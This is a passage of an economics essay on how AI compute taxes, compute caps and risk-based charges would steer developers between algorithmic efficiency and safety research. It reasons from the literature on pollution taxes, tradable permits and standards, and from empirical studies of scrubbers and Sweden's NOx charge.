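# How AI taxes and compute caps change the incentives for safety research and algorithmic efficiency

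## What is taxed, what is capped and what research could respond

A government that wants to reduce or delay the development of some kind of artificial intelligence (AI) can tax developers for building it or forbid them to build beyond a limit. The simplest taxes and caps apply to compute, the computing work used to train, study and run AI systems. A compute tax charges developers for each unit of compute they use, and a compute cap legally limits how much they may use in a single training run, in total or for a given purpose.

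A tax or a cap reduces the amount of AI that firms build and changes which research is worth their money. A developer that pays tax on every operation, or has used up its compute allowance, has a reason to get more out of each operation. Whether it also has a reason to make its systems safer depends on the design of the tax or cap. Economists have studied the same problem for pollution for several decades, and most of their vocabulary carries over to AI, with one exception that concerns efficiency.

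### Smoke, taxes and permits

A mill owner pays for coal and labour but not for the damage that the mill's smoke does to the neighbours. Economists call an uncompensated cost to third parties an externality. The British economist Arthur Pigou used industrial smoke as an example of such a cost in 1920, as Faivre and Cen (2026) note in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of possible AI taxes and the harms that might justify them. A corrective tax, also called a Pigouvian tax after him, charges the owner for each unit of pollution an amount equal to the damage that one more unit does. The owner then cuts pollution wherever that costs less than paying the tax.

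Suppose two mills each emit 100 tonnes of smoke a year, and each tonne does $40 of damage. Each mill could filter out up to half of its smoke, at $25 a tonne for mill A and $70 a tonne for mill B. Filtering is one kind of abatement, which means reducing pollution either by producing less or by using cleaner technology. With a tax of $40 a tonne, mill A filters 50 tonnes, while mill B filters nothing and pays the tax on all 100. Together they emit 150 tonnes.

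The government could reach the same total by capping each mill at 75 tonnes. Mill A would then spend $625 on filtering and mill B would spend $1,750, or $2,375 together. Tradable permits reduce the cost. The government issues 75 permits to each mill and lets the mills trade. Mill A will sell a permit for anything above $25, and mill B will pay up to $70 for one, so mill B buys 25 permits and stops filtering. Mill A filters 50 tonnes for $1,250, and total smoke is still 150 tonnes.

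The $40 tax and the 150 permits are equally stringent because, with today's technology, they lead to the same amount of smoke. Their effects differ when technology improves, because a tax fixes the price of pollution while permits fix the amount. If mill B finds a filter that works for $30 a tonne, the tax makes filtering worthwhile there too, and smoke falls to 100 tonnes. Under the permits, smoke stays at 150 tonnes and the price of a permit drops.

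A corrective tax also requires someone to know the $40 figure. Faivre and Cen point out that such taxes work poorly when the damage is hard to estimate. They add that firms may treat the tax as a fee and carry on, which matters more when no later payment could undo the harm.

### Compute, algorithms and safety techniques

The technical inputs to an AI system are data, algorithms and compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is the easiest of the three to govern. Training a large model can take thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power, which is hard to hide. Chips are physical objects, so a government can keep them from a buyer, and only a few companies carry out the key steps in making them. Regulators can also measure compute in chip-hours or in floating-point operations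 (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that a chip performs. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to control because anyone who has them can copy them and pass them on.

Algorithms are the procedures that turn data and compute into a working model, and they keep improving. Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of physical compute. The Transformer, the 2017 network design on which modern language models rest, raised it a great deal, and Sastry and colleagues note that its inventors used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers already had. Effective compute puts the two quantities together:

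E = A × C

Here C is physical compute, A is algorithmic efficiency relative to some starting year, and E is effective compute. If the law caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP and a developer's algorithms become three times as efficient, the effective compute of a run at the cap triples and the run is still legal.

Sastry and colleagues list both algorithmic and hardware progress among the things that can defeat compute-based rules. Faster chips loosen a limit set in chip-hours, because each chip can do more operations per hour, but they do not loosen a limit set in FLOP. Their list also includes narrow models that need little compute but are still dangerous, such as specialised systems for military use.

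A safety technique is a method that lowers the chance or size of harm from a system of a given capability. A developer might remove material about pathogens from the training data, or have a second model monitor an AI agent and halt it when something looks wrong. Safety techniques also use compute, so a flat compute tax makes the monitoring model more expensive to run, along with every other use of compute.

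### Price or quantity, compute or risk

Debates over an AI tax or a compute cap usually combine two questions. The first is whether the government should set a price or a quantity. The second is whether the rule should apply to compute or to risk, meaning the estimated chance and size of the harm a system may cause.

The mills show why the second choice matters. A government could tax coal instead of smoke, and coal is easier to measure. But a filter doesn't reduce the coal tax, so the tax gives the owner no reason to buy one. It does give the owner a reason to buy a boiler that gets more work out of each tonne. In this comparison, coal stands for compute and filters stand for safety techniques.

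| | The government sets a price | The government sets a quantity |
|---|---|---|
| **The rule applies to compute** | **Compute tax:** a charge per operation or chip-hour | **Compute cap:** a maximum number of operations or chip-hours, with or without tradable permits |
| **The rule applies to risk** | **Risk-based charge:** a payment that rises with the estimated harm and falls when safeguards lower the estimate | **Risk limit:** a maximum estimated harm, which a developer may not exceed |

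What matters about each cell, for anyone who wants to steer research, is which kinds of research it makes profitable.

In Faivre and Cen's survey, the design closest to a compute tax is a charge on each unit of data-centre compute. They would also apply it to a company's own data centres, since a large developer could otherwise avoid the charge by building data centres instead of renting. Sastry and colleagues discuss a physical cap on compute, which would limit the connections between chips so that no one could join too many of them into one machine.

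The risk row has fewer worked examples. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give one for the risk limit, under which companies "must incur less than 1% existential risk per month," as estimated by independent assessors. They consider this the best regime if someone could run it well, but concede that it needs more preparation than a compute limit and leaves more room for government incompetence or malice. No proposal for a risk-based charge is as concrete. Faivre and Cen come closest, with tax reductions for firms whose systems do well on safety benchmarks, but they warn that firms could learn to pass the benchmarks while the risk hardly changes.

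A regulator can count operations but has to estimate risk, and Faivre and Cen call estimates of catastrophic risk inherently speculative.

Some proposals do not fit neatly into the table. A limit on capability lies between the two rows. Unlike a compute cap, it counts gains from better algorithms, but it still gives the developer no credit for a safety technique. A permit system could weight each operation by the risk of the system it helps to train, which would put it in both rows.

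### Three directions for research

A rough formula helps to keep the kinds of research apart. Write expected harm as

H = s × h(A × C)

where h is the harm to expect, without safeguards, from a system built with that much effective compute, and s is the share of it that remains once the developer has applied its safety techniques. The formula is a simplification, since real safeguards may fail just when a system becomes much more capable, in which case s would depend on A × C too.

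Research on algorithmic efficiency raises A, so the developer gets more capability per unit of compute. For the mills, a similar gain would be good for everyone, because a boiler that burns less coal per yard of cloth also makes less smoke per yard. Faivre and Cen apply this reasoning to data centres. They expect a tax on electricity or water to push companies toward more efficient training, and they count that as a success. It is one if the harm is a strained power grid, but if the harm comes from what the model can do, a more efficient algorithm gives the developer more dangerous capability for the same tax. Faivre and Cen do cover this case by requiring that a substitute lower net harm instead of moving it outside the tax base. Algorithmic efficiency may be the clearest example of a substitute that fails this condition.

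Research on safety at a given capability lowers s and leaves A unchanged, though some safer methods are less efficient. Lifland and colleagues imagine companies agreeing to use algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. Under a compute cap, a developer that switched to them would lose nine-tenths of its effective compute and get nothing in return from the regulator. Under a risk limit, the same switch would lower its assessed risk and so leave it room to continue development.

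Some research does both. Training a model on human feedback is a plausible case, since it can make the model better at following instructions, which customers pay for, and at refusing dangerous requests. A developer has a commercial reason to do this kind of work under almost any instrument, but it may not reduce total harm. Suppose a technique doubles A and cuts s by 30%, and h grows in proportion to effective compute. If the developer uses as much physical compute as before, expected harm is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 times what it was, even though each unit of capability is safer. A risk limit that was already binding would stop the developer at about 1.43 times the old effective compute, because 1.43 × 0.7 is roughly 1.

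### Proposals in late 2026

By the end of 2026 American politicians and researchers had proposed many AI taxes, hardly any of them about catastrophic risk. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, an October paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, sorts the proposals by who pays. Ten fall on data centres and ten on AI companies and their products. The rest cover chips, data, automation and general tax reform. The paper's stated aims for such taxes include raising revenue, making data centres bear the costs they impose on communities, discouraging layoffs and checking concentrated power. The closest proposals to a compute tax are a tax on cloud computing and a tax on tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Faivre and Cen observe that taxes on the use of AI services mostly leave training untaxed, and the same would be true of a token tax.

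Politicians' proposals follow the same pattern. According to Faivre and Cen, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time, stock-based tax on large AI companies to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly proposed that technology firms pay into a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment. Virginia lawmakers approved what seems to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

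Faivre and Cen treat catastrophic risk as an externality that developers leave out of their decisions about scaling and release. They suggest excess-profit and windfall taxes to address it, but admit that these do not price any particular harm at the margin. A developer that made its model safer would owe the same share of its profits as before. Faivre and Cen are wary of tying liability to model size or training compute instead, because firms would restructure around any threshold.

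Taxes have one political advantage in the United States. Congress can pass them through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most other bills need a supermajority to overcome a filibuster.

Proposals to slow AI down mostly limit quantities. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models, signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Lifland and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, responded on August 5 with a list of domestic options. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. Another would require companies to spend perhaps 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety work that they publish, leaving little for other research. A third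 would let companies automate AI research only with older models, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The last option on the list is the risk limit.

Three serious frontier AI bills were pending in Congress in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a common structure in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

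The SAFE AI Act goes furthest toward limiting the pace of development. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed on December 2, in a news release that Targeted News Service carried. The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development (quoted in Hashim and colleagues).

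The "or" in that clause allows bounds with different effects. Compute is an obvious input, and a bound on it would still let a developer gain from better algorithms, while a bound on the growth of capabilities would not. The draft also makes developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. This is a little like a price on risk, although a company pays only after the harm and only if it still can. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt dangerous models almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

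## Comparing taxes, permits and standards as rewards for cleaner technology

Any rule on AI that Congress passes will apply to technology that keeps changing after the vote. Environmental economists have worked on this problem since the 1970s. In their standard comparison, a regulator sets a tax, a number of permits or a standard to suit firms' existing technology. A cleaner technology then becomes available, and the regulator leaves the rule unchanged. Real regulators revise their rules, and firms that expect a revision behave differently, but the fixed rule is the simplest case and most of the vocabulary comes from it.

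A standard in this literature is usually a limit on what each firm may emit, with no trading between firms. A compute cap that applies separately to each developer has the same form. Economists also distinguish adoption, which means installing a technology that already exists, from invention. They began by ranking the instruments on how well they encourage adoption, but this early ranking was wrong.

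### The early ranking

In 1989 Scott Milliman and Raymond Prince asked how much an industry would save under each instrument if all its firms switched to a cleaner technology. In the survey *Dynamic incentives by environmental policy instruments*, Requate (2005) reports that they ranked auctioned permits first, emission taxes and abatement subsidies next, and free permits and standards last. In *Incentives for Advanced Pollution Abatement Technology at the Industry Level*, Jung, Krutilla and Boyd (1996) found the same order for an industry whose firms differ, except that free permits ranked above standards. To include standards, they had to assume that the government gave each firm its own standard, matched to what the firm would have emitted under a tax.

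A small example reproduces the ranking. Suppose an industry has many identical firms, each of which emits 10 tonnes of a pollutant when nothing restrains it. Cutting its emissions to *e* tonnes costs a firm

(10 − e)² / 2 dollars with the old technology, and

(10 − e)² / 4 dollars with the new one.

The new technology therefore halves the cost of any given cut. With the old technology, a firm emitting *e* tonnes would pay about 10 − *e* dollars to remove one more. A tax of $4 a tonne leads it to stop cutting at 6 tonnes, because further cuts would cost more than the tax. If the government instead issues six permits per firm, they trade at $4. A standard of 6 tonnes per firm gives the same emissions, so the three instruments are equally stringent.

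If every firm switches to the new technology under the tax, each cuts its emissions to 2 tonnes. Its abatement spending rises from $8 to $16 and its tax bill falls from $24 to $8, so its total spending falls from $32 to $24, a saving of $8.

Under permits, the industry still emits 6 tonnes per firm, so abatement costs each firm $4 instead of $8. The permit price drops to $2 because removing one more tonne now costs $2. If firms buy their permits at auction, each firm's permit bill falls from $24 to $12, and it saves $16 in total. A firm with free permits, or under a standard, saves only the $4 on abatement.

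The savings are then $16 under auctioned permits, $8 under the tax and $4 under free permits or a standard, which matches Milliman and Prince's ranking.

### What the last adopter gains

These savings are real, but they don't give a small firm a reason to adopt, because it cannot move the permit price by itself. If all the others adopt, the price falls to $2 and the firm gets the cheaper permits whether or not it adopts too.

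The last firm's incentive to switch is the amount it would gain after the permit price has already fallen. With permits at $2, a firm that kept the old technology would remove 2 tonnes for $2 and hold eight permits worth $16, for a total cost of $18. With the new technology, it would remove 4 tonnes for $4 and hold six permits worth $12, for a total cost of $16. The last firm therefore gains only $2 by switching. It would gain $4 under the standard and the full $8 under the tax, because the tax rate stays at $4 however many firms have switched.

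Till Requate and Wolfram Unold set this out in a 2003 article with the subtitle "Will the true ranking please stand up?" The article won a 2004 award from EAERE, the European association of environmental and resource economists, whose citation highlighted that a single firm's incentive cannot be inferred from industry-wide savings. Requate credits Kennedy and Laplante with a similar objection in 1999, and Montero (2002) explains in *Permits, Standards, and Technology Innovation* that the early studies had confused a firm's incentive with the change in its total bill.

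The correction changes how many firms adopt the new technology. If it costs $5 to install, only about a quarter of firms would adopt it under auctioned permits. The early ranking suggests that all of them would, since $16 is far more than $5.

A firm gains p²/2 dollars by switching when the permit price is *p*. The first adopters gain almost $8 because the price is still close to $4, but each adopter needs fewer permits, which lowers the price. Adoption stops when the gain falls to $5, at a price of about $3.16. At that price, a firm with the old technology removes *p* tonnes and a firm with the new one removes 2*p*. If a share *x* of firms has adopted, the average cut is p(1 + x), and the number of permits fixes that average at 4 tonnes. So x = 4/3.16 − 1, or about 26%.

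Under the tax all firms adopt, because each gains $8 for its $5. Under the standard none do. Other installation costs give other patterns:

| Cost of installing the technology | Tax | Permits | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $2 | All firms adopt | All | All |
| $2 to $4 | All | Some | All |
| $4 to $8 | All | Some | None |
| More than $8 | None | None | None |

The tax always ranks at least as high as the other instruments here, but which of the others ranks last depends on the cost. Requate reaches the same conclusion more generally for a regulator who does not foresee the new technology.

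Whether firms got their permits free or at auction makes no difference to adoption. A firm can sell any permit it doesn't need, so using one fewer is worth the market price in either case. The early ranking had placed free and auctioned permits far apart.

### Why more adoption can be worse

New equipment costs money, and so does the extra abatement that firms do once they have it. Society gains only if the pollution they remove would have done more damage than the equipment and extra abatement cost together.

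Keep the installation cost at $5 and suppose that each tonne does $4 of damage, however much firms emit. The $4 tax is then still correct after the invention, and it is right for all firms to switch. But damage often rises with the amount of pollution. Suppose that one more tonne does $4 of damage when firms emit 6 tonnes on average, as before, but that this falls steadily to zero as average emissions fall to 2 tonnes. The same tax was correct before the invention and is now much too high. Adding up damage, abatement and installation gives the cost to society per firm:

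| | Constant damage per tonne | Damage per tonne rises with emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the invention | $32.0 | $16.0 |
| Tax | $29.0 | $21.0 |
| Permits | $31.6 | $15.6 |
| Standard | $32.0 | $16.0 |
| Best possible outcome | $29.0 | $15.3 |

In the right-hand column, the tax turns a useful invention into a loss of $5 per firm. Every firm installs the technology and then keeps paying up to $4 a tonne to remove pollution that does almost no damage. In the best outcome, about 53% of firms would adopt the technology. Adoption is 100% under the tax and 26% under permits, but permits come much closer to the lowest possible cost.

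Requate and Unold, in *On the Incentives Created by Policy Instruments to Adopt Advanced Abatement Technology*, found the same pattern in an industry of many dissimilar firms. If the regulator fixes its target before the technology appears, firms invest too much under a tax and too little under permits, whether free or auctioned.

### Inventing and licensing

The comparison so far assumes that the new technology already exists. A firm deciding whether to invent it will consider what other firms would pay for it, as well as what it would save by using the technology itself.

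*Instrument Choice for Environmental Protection When Technological Innovation is Endogenous* (Fischer, Parry and Pizer, 1998 working paper; journal article 2003) models one inventor among many identical polluting firms. The inventor first decides how much to spend on research, then patents the result and offers licences to the other firms. Finally, all firms choose how much to emit at the going tax rate or permit price.

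The other firms can also imitate the invention without infringing the patent, but the imitation is not quite as good. The inventor therefore cannot charge more for a licence than the original's advantage over the imitation is worth to them. This limit applies even though no firm in the model ends up using the imitation.

If the earlier example has 100 firms and installation is free, a licence under the tax is worth $8 to each of the other 99 firms. The inventor also saves $8 on its own emissions, so the invention is worth $800 to it. Under permits, a licence is worth only $2 once every firm has the technology. The inventor then earns $198 in fees plus its own saving, which is $16 if it buys its permits at auction and $4 if it got them free.

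| Value of the invention to its inventor | Tax | Auctioned permits | Free permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No imitation | $800 | $214 | $202 |
| A free copy gives half the benefit | $404 | $115 | $103 |
| A free copy gives the whole benefit | $8 | $16 | $4 |

The $16 from the early ranking counts again, this time with a justification. The inventor lowers the permit price by licensing its technology to everyone, so its reward includes what it saves on its own permits. It cannot charge the other firms for their savings on permits, because each of them would get the lower price without a licence. Milliman and Prince had assumed that an inventor collects a fixed share of the whole industry's savings, including those from cheaper permits. Fischer and colleagues allow that this assumption may be closer to the truth in a small industry, where the inventor could bargain with all the other firms as a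 group.

Auctioned permits lose even this advantage if the inventor is an outside supplier with no emissions of its own, as is common in pollution control. Requate cites a finding that the machinery industry developed 81% of innovations for cleaning up air emissions, while only 5% were for use in that industry.

Fischer and colleagues also ran simulations, with a baseline of 100 firms that were already cutting emissions by 20%, constant damage per tonne, and research costs at which it would be worth reducing abatement costs by 20%. With no imitation, permits of either kind produced less than 60% as much innovation as the tax. Auctioned permits overtook the tax when copying gave other firms about 70% of the technological improvement, but by then there was little innovation under any instrument, and the difference was small.

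The shape of the damage curve mattered far more. In one set of simulations with many firms, cheap research and little imitation, the tax achieved 99% of the best attainable welfare gain, and permits only 13%. Fischer and colleagues then changed one assumption, making damage rise steeply with emissions. Permits now achieved nearly 60% of the best attainable gain. The tax produced more than two and a half times the ideal amount of innovation and a welfare loss about 16 times as large as the best attainable gain.

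This is the same problem as in the right-hand column of the welfare table, but worse because firms also spend too much on research. A tax works better when damage per tonne is fairly constant, and permits work better when it rises steeply. Martin Weitzman found a similar rule in 1974 for costs that change unpredictably after the government has chosen between the two.

Auctioned permits can also perform badly. When there are few firms and little initial abatement, the inventor buys a large share of the permits, so it gains a lot by pushing their price down. In one such simulation, the inventor did 5.7 times the ideal amount of research, and the loss was more than 22 times the best attainable gain. I would not rely heavily on the exact figure, and Fischer and colleagues themselves doubt that firms in such a small industry would ignore their power over prices.

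An inventor may also hold its technology back. Calel (2011), in *Market-based instruments and technology choices*, a synthesis of these models, explains that each extra licence adds to the inventor's income under a tax, but under permits it lowers the permit price and therefore the fee that any firm will pay. Suppose an outside supplier owns the technology in the example and installation costs $1. Under permits, the supplier could sell a licence to every firm for $1, but it earns more by charging about $2.40 and selling to only 54% of them. Under the tax, it would charge $7 and sell to every firm. Calel points out that the inventor has most reason to hold back when the technology cuts emissions a lot and has no good substitute, which is also when society loses most from the delay.

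### When there are only a few competitors

The firms in these examples don't consider how their research affects a rival's sales, but the firms in Montero's model do. Two firms sell the same product, each chooses how much to make, and the price depends on their combined output. This market is more like frontier AI, where a few companies compete, than like an industry of a hundred small polluters.

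Montero compares four rules: free permits, auctioned permits, emission standards (which limit a firm's total emissions) and performance standards (which limit its emissions per unit of output). The comparison leaves out taxes.

Research always benefits a firm directly by making its own abatement cheaper. With only two firms, it also changes how much the rival produces. Under either standard, research lowers costs only for the firm that does it, so that firm produces more and its rival produces less. Under tradable permits, the research also lowers the permit price for both firms. The rival's costs fall too, so it produces more, and the firm that did the research loses some of the benefit.

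In Montero's numerical example, a first small improvement has a direct benefit of 0.25 under every rule. Adding the effects on the rival and on the permit price brings the total reward to 0.59 under the performance standard, 0.44 under the emission standard, 0.40 under auctioned permits and 0.10 under free permits. Auctioned permits give a larger reward than free ones because the firm has to buy all its permits at auction, so it gains when they get cheaper.

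The order of the rewards depends on how strongly demand responds to price. If it responds strongly, neither firm has much market power, and in Montero's second example the four rewards lie between about 16.2 and 17.3, with auctioned permits slightly ahead.

With many small, identical firms, Montero finds that emission standards, free permits and auctioned permits all reward research equally, and performance standards reward it less. In the earlier example, by contrast, the last adopter gained $4 under a standard and $2 under permits. The results differ because Montero's firms choose how far to improve their technology, so their incentive depends on the value of one more small improvement. That value is the same under permits and an emission standard when abatement is equal. A firm that must adopt a whole new technology or none of it compares its costs with and without the technology. Cheap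 permits lower its costs without the technology, so it gains less by adopting.

### When no ranking holds

The tax's lead in adoption depends on firms being too small to move prices, obeying the rule and not expecting a better technology next year, and on the new technology making every further tonne cheaper to remove. Without these conditions the order can change, and Requate finds no general ranking for markets with imperfect competition. Fischer and colleagues also find no instrument that is always best for invention, and they recommend looking at the circumstances of each pollutant.

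The comparison depends on whether firms comply. *Environmental Policy Instruments*, a study of firms that only partly comply, finds that cheating does not change the incentive to adopt cleaner technology under a tax and can strengthen it under a standard. Under permits, cheating weakens the incentive only if enough firms cheat to lower the permit price.

A firm that expects a better technology may wait, even when the present one would pay for itself. Requate describes work by Daan van Soest in which stricter policy made firms wait longer, and neither an energy tax nor a limit on energy use always led to earlier adoption than the other.

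The last condition fails for a common kind of progress. Calel separates filters, which clean up after production, from technologies that reduce the pollution from each unit of input or output. A filter becomes more valuable as the tax rises, but a cleaner production process may not.

A mill that already makes *q* bales of cloth earns 10 − *q* dollars of profit, before tax, from one more bale. Each bale produces a tonne of smoke. With a tax of $8 a tonne, the mill makes 2 bales and emits 2 tonnes. A new boiler that halves the smoke per bale also halves the tax per bale, to $4. The mill then makes 6 bales and emits 3 tonnes, so the cleaner boiler increases its emissions. With a tax of $4 a tonne, the same boiler would have reduced the mill's emissions from 6 tonnes to 4.

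The boiler is worth $14 to the mill at a tax of $4 a tonne and almost $17 at a tax of $6.67. Above that rate, its value falls, reaching $12.50 at a tax of $10. A higher tax can make a firm less willing to pay for a cleaner process. *Does more stringent environmental regulation induce or reduce technology adoption?* (Perino and Requate, 2012) shows that this is bound to happen when emissions are proportional to output and the new technology reduces emissions per unit. The share of firms that adopt it rises and then falls as policy gets stricter. Perino and Requate add that the best share follows the same pattern as damage rises more steeply, so the fall isn't a mistake by the regulator.

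Some evidence suggests that such technologies exist outside the models. *Diffusion and adoption of advanced emission abatement technology induced by permit trading* (2020) cites estimates that new production processes in Korea raised the cost of removing one more unit of sulphur dioxide.

### The assumption that innovation is abatement

Nearly all these models assume that the government taxes or limits the thing that does the damage, and even the boiler fits this assumption. A tonne of smoke is as harmful after the invention as before, so if emissions fall, harm falls too. If emissions rise, as they did at the mill, the firm pays for every extra tonne. The innovation is a form of abatement, a cheaper way to do less damage, and the models predict only how much of it each instrument will bring about.

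*The Merits of New Pollutants and How to Get Them* (Perino, 2006) considers technologies that reduce one pollutant and create another. Catalytic converters cut a car's carbon monoxide but raise its sulphur oxides. Some of the chemicals that replaced ozone-destroying refrigerants may cause cancer. Perino's model can assess such inventions because the government sets a separate tax or permit limit for the new pollutant once it appears. Otherwise, Perino notes, firms could replace a regulated pollutant with an unregulated one.

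For AI, this assumption matters more than any of the conditions on the ranking, because compute is more like the mills' coal than their smoke. Suppose a developer makes its algorithms twice as efficient and cuts its compute from 6 units to 4. Its tax bill falls by a third, and a regulator who treated compute like smoke would record a third less pollution. But the developer's effective compute rises from 6 units to 8, and if expected harm grows in proportion, it also rises by a third. A developer that kept its old algorithms and halved the expected harm with a safety technique would still owe tax on all 6 units.

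## Judging from pollution control how research responds

Economists have tested whether firms redirect their research in response to such payments, mostly by counting patents on pollution control. Each patent lists its owner, date and technical class, so researchers can see who invented what before and after a rule changed.

Patents are a rough measure of invention. Vollebergh (2007), in *Differential Impact of Environmental Policy Instruments on Technological Change*, a review of this research, points out that firms leave some inventions unpatented and take out other patents only to deter rivals. Comparing policy instruments is even harder, because governments have mostly used standards, often apply several rules to the same pollutant at once, and rarely run experiments. Vollebergh concludes that environmental policy clearly affects invention, but that very few studies compare the effects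 of different instruments.

### Cheaper scrubbers and cleaner scrubbers

One of those few studies concerns scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust of coal-fired power stations. In 1977 the US Congress required most new coal plants to install a scrubber that removed 90% of the gas, or 70% if their emissions were already low. In 1990 it repealed the requirement and created a national market in tradable permits, which opened in 1995 with the 263 dirtiest plants.

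Under the 90% rule, a plant gained nothing from a scrubber that removed 95%, but it did gain from one that was cheaper to run. Under permits, a plant gains from both improvements, because each extra tonne removed leaves it with one more permit to sell or one fewer to buy. In *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, Popp (2001) looked for this difference in 180 scrubbers that American plants brought into service between 1973 and 1997.

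For each year, he added up the US patents on sulphur dioxide control granted since 1900. He gave the most weight to patents about four years old, because an invention takes time to reach the market and later becomes obsolete. He then estimated how this stock of knowledge affected a new scrubber's removal rate and running costs, allowing for the price of low-sulphur coal and the rules each plant faced. The table shows a patent's effects four years after it was granted, with savings in 1982 dollars.

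| | Before the permit law | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Patents granted per year | 71 | 66 |
| Rise in removal rate from one patent | 0.0003 points | 0.024 points |
| Rise in removal rate from one year's patents | 0.02 points | 1.58 points |
| Yearly saving per scrubber from one patent | $4,077 | $6,445 |

Research under the scrubber requirement made scrubbers cheaper to run but barely increased the share of pollution they removed. Of the scrubbers installed under the 90% rule, 44% removed exactly 90% and only 17% removed more. After the permit law, 73% removed at least 95%.

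Designs for better scrubbers may already have existed in the 1980s, when nobody had a reason to buy them. Popp tested this by assuming that a patent has its greatest effect after 17 years, so inventions from the late 1970s would have affected removal most in the mid-1990s. The older patents still had almost no effect.

The comparison has weak points. Only 26 of the scrubbers date from the permit years, and the 1990 law also specifically rewarded scrubbers by giving extra permits to plants whose equipment removed at least 90%. Anything else that steadily improved scrubbers during the 1990s would look like an effect of the new patents. But the main result is what we would expect from the two sets of incentives. It matters for AI because a safety standard with a pass mark, like the earlier 90% rule, gives developers an incentive to pass more cheaply.

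### Low permit prices and falling patent counts

The total number of patents did not rise when permit trading began. In a 2012 study, Margaret Taylor examined the sulphur market and a market for nitrogen oxides in the north-eastern states. According to Berkeley Lab, the US national laboratory where she worked, patenting in both cases peaked before the programmes became law and, once trading began, dropped to levels not seen since national regulation started in 1970. The decline extended to technologies with a wide range of costs and technical designs, according to the abstract quoted in Legal Planet's *Pollution Markets Haven't Stimulated Innovation* (2012).

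Low permit prices explain much of this. Popp reports that forecasters had expected sulphur permits to sell for $250 to $350 a ton in the first phase, but the price fell towards $100 and sometimes below it. Railway deregulation had made it cheap to ship low-sulphur coal from the western United States, so many plants switched to it. Scrubbers accounted for only about 45% of the reduction in emissions in 1995.

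Plants also saved up a large stock of unused permits, so everyone could see that permit prices would stay low for years. Some plants cancelled their orders for clean equipment. Inventors, who often worked for other companies, could expect to sell less. Taylor criticizes the government for not tightening the caps, even though tighter ones had turned out to cost little and new science showed that they would protect health. Politicians seldom set a target without evidence that industry can meet it, and less research would produce less of that evidence.

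Grist's *Does cap-and-trade produce technological innovation* interprets the same events differently. It argues that firms overestimated how much new technology the caps would require and did too much research beforehand, so part of the later fall was a correction. On this account, a tighter cap would have kept the price up and the research going. The two accounts agree on how low prices discouraged inventors, but differ on whether to blame permit trading or weak targets. The Grist article also acknowledges that governments may never set the targets tight enough.

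The early peak also makes a rule's effect harder to measure. If firms start their research when they first expect a rule, anyone who compares the years just before and just after it takes effect will mistake the early response for normal activity.

### A Swedish charge that plants got back

Sweden put a price on a pollutant instead of fixing its quantity. In 1992 it began to charge large combustion plants 40 kronor for each kilogram of nitrogen oxides they emitted, and required them to meter their emissions continuously. The government returns almost all the money to the same plants, in proportion to the useful energy each produces.

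Suppose two plants each produce one gigawatt-hour, and one emits 300 kilograms while the other emits 500. They pay 12,000 and 20,000 kronor, and each gets 16,000 back, so the scheme in effect transfers 4,000 kronor from the dirtier plant to the cleaner one. With hundreds of plants in the scheme, one plant hardly affects the size of the refund, so removing another kilogram still saves it almost the full 40 kronor.

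*Innovation Effects of the Swedish NOx Charge* (Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, 2009) reports that under Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides (NOx), emissions per unit of energy fell by 40% in about three years and had halved by 2007, from 407 to 205 kilograms per gigawatt-hour. *Innovation and diffusion of environmental technology* (Sterner and Turnheim, 2009) reports that the best firms cut their emissions by about 70% and that most others improved even faster, so the typical firm caught up with best practice. *Refunded emission payments and diffusion of NOx abatement technologies in Sweden* (Bonilla Londoño, Coria and colleagues, 2015) found that the charge also had a significant effect on the adoption of equipment that cleans the exhaust after burning.

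Many of the early cuts in emissions required no invention. In a survey of 114 plants, about a third of the reductions up to 1996 cost nothing or almost nothing. Operators were already adjusting their boilers constantly, and the meters let them track emissions as they did so.

Total emissions stayed at about 15,000 tonnes a year, partly because the government extended the charge from about 200 plants to about 400. The plants in the scheme also produced 77% more energy in 2007 than in 1992, and the refund gave them no reason to produce less, because it rises with output.

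Cutting nitrogen oxides often raised emissions of carbon monoxide, nitrous oxide and ammonia, a kind of substitution that Perino's model of new pollutants describes. By one estimate, the damage from these increases equaled 23% of the charge's total cost. Inflation also reduced the real value of the charge by 28% between 1992 and 2007, which Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner think may help explain why progress slowed. Sweden had set emission limits for individual plants in 1988, so the charge was not the only rule in force.

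The Swedish charge is the closest of these policies to a risk-based charge on AI, because plants paid for the harmful emissions themselves and could lower the bill in any way they liked. But a meter in the chimney measured those emissions, and no one has an equivalent for the risk from an AI system.

### Europe's carbon market

The best-designed study of invention under permits is about the European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005 and covered more than 12,000 power stations and industrial plants in 24 countries. The rules exempted small plants to save on administration, so a firm with one large plant needed permits, while a firm of the same size with several small plants might not.

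*Environmental policy and directed technological change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) used this accident of the rules. It matched 3,428 firms in the market with 4,373 firms outside it in the same country and industry, with similar ages, sales and patent records. It then compared how each group's low-carbon patenting changed between 2000–2004 and 2005–2009.

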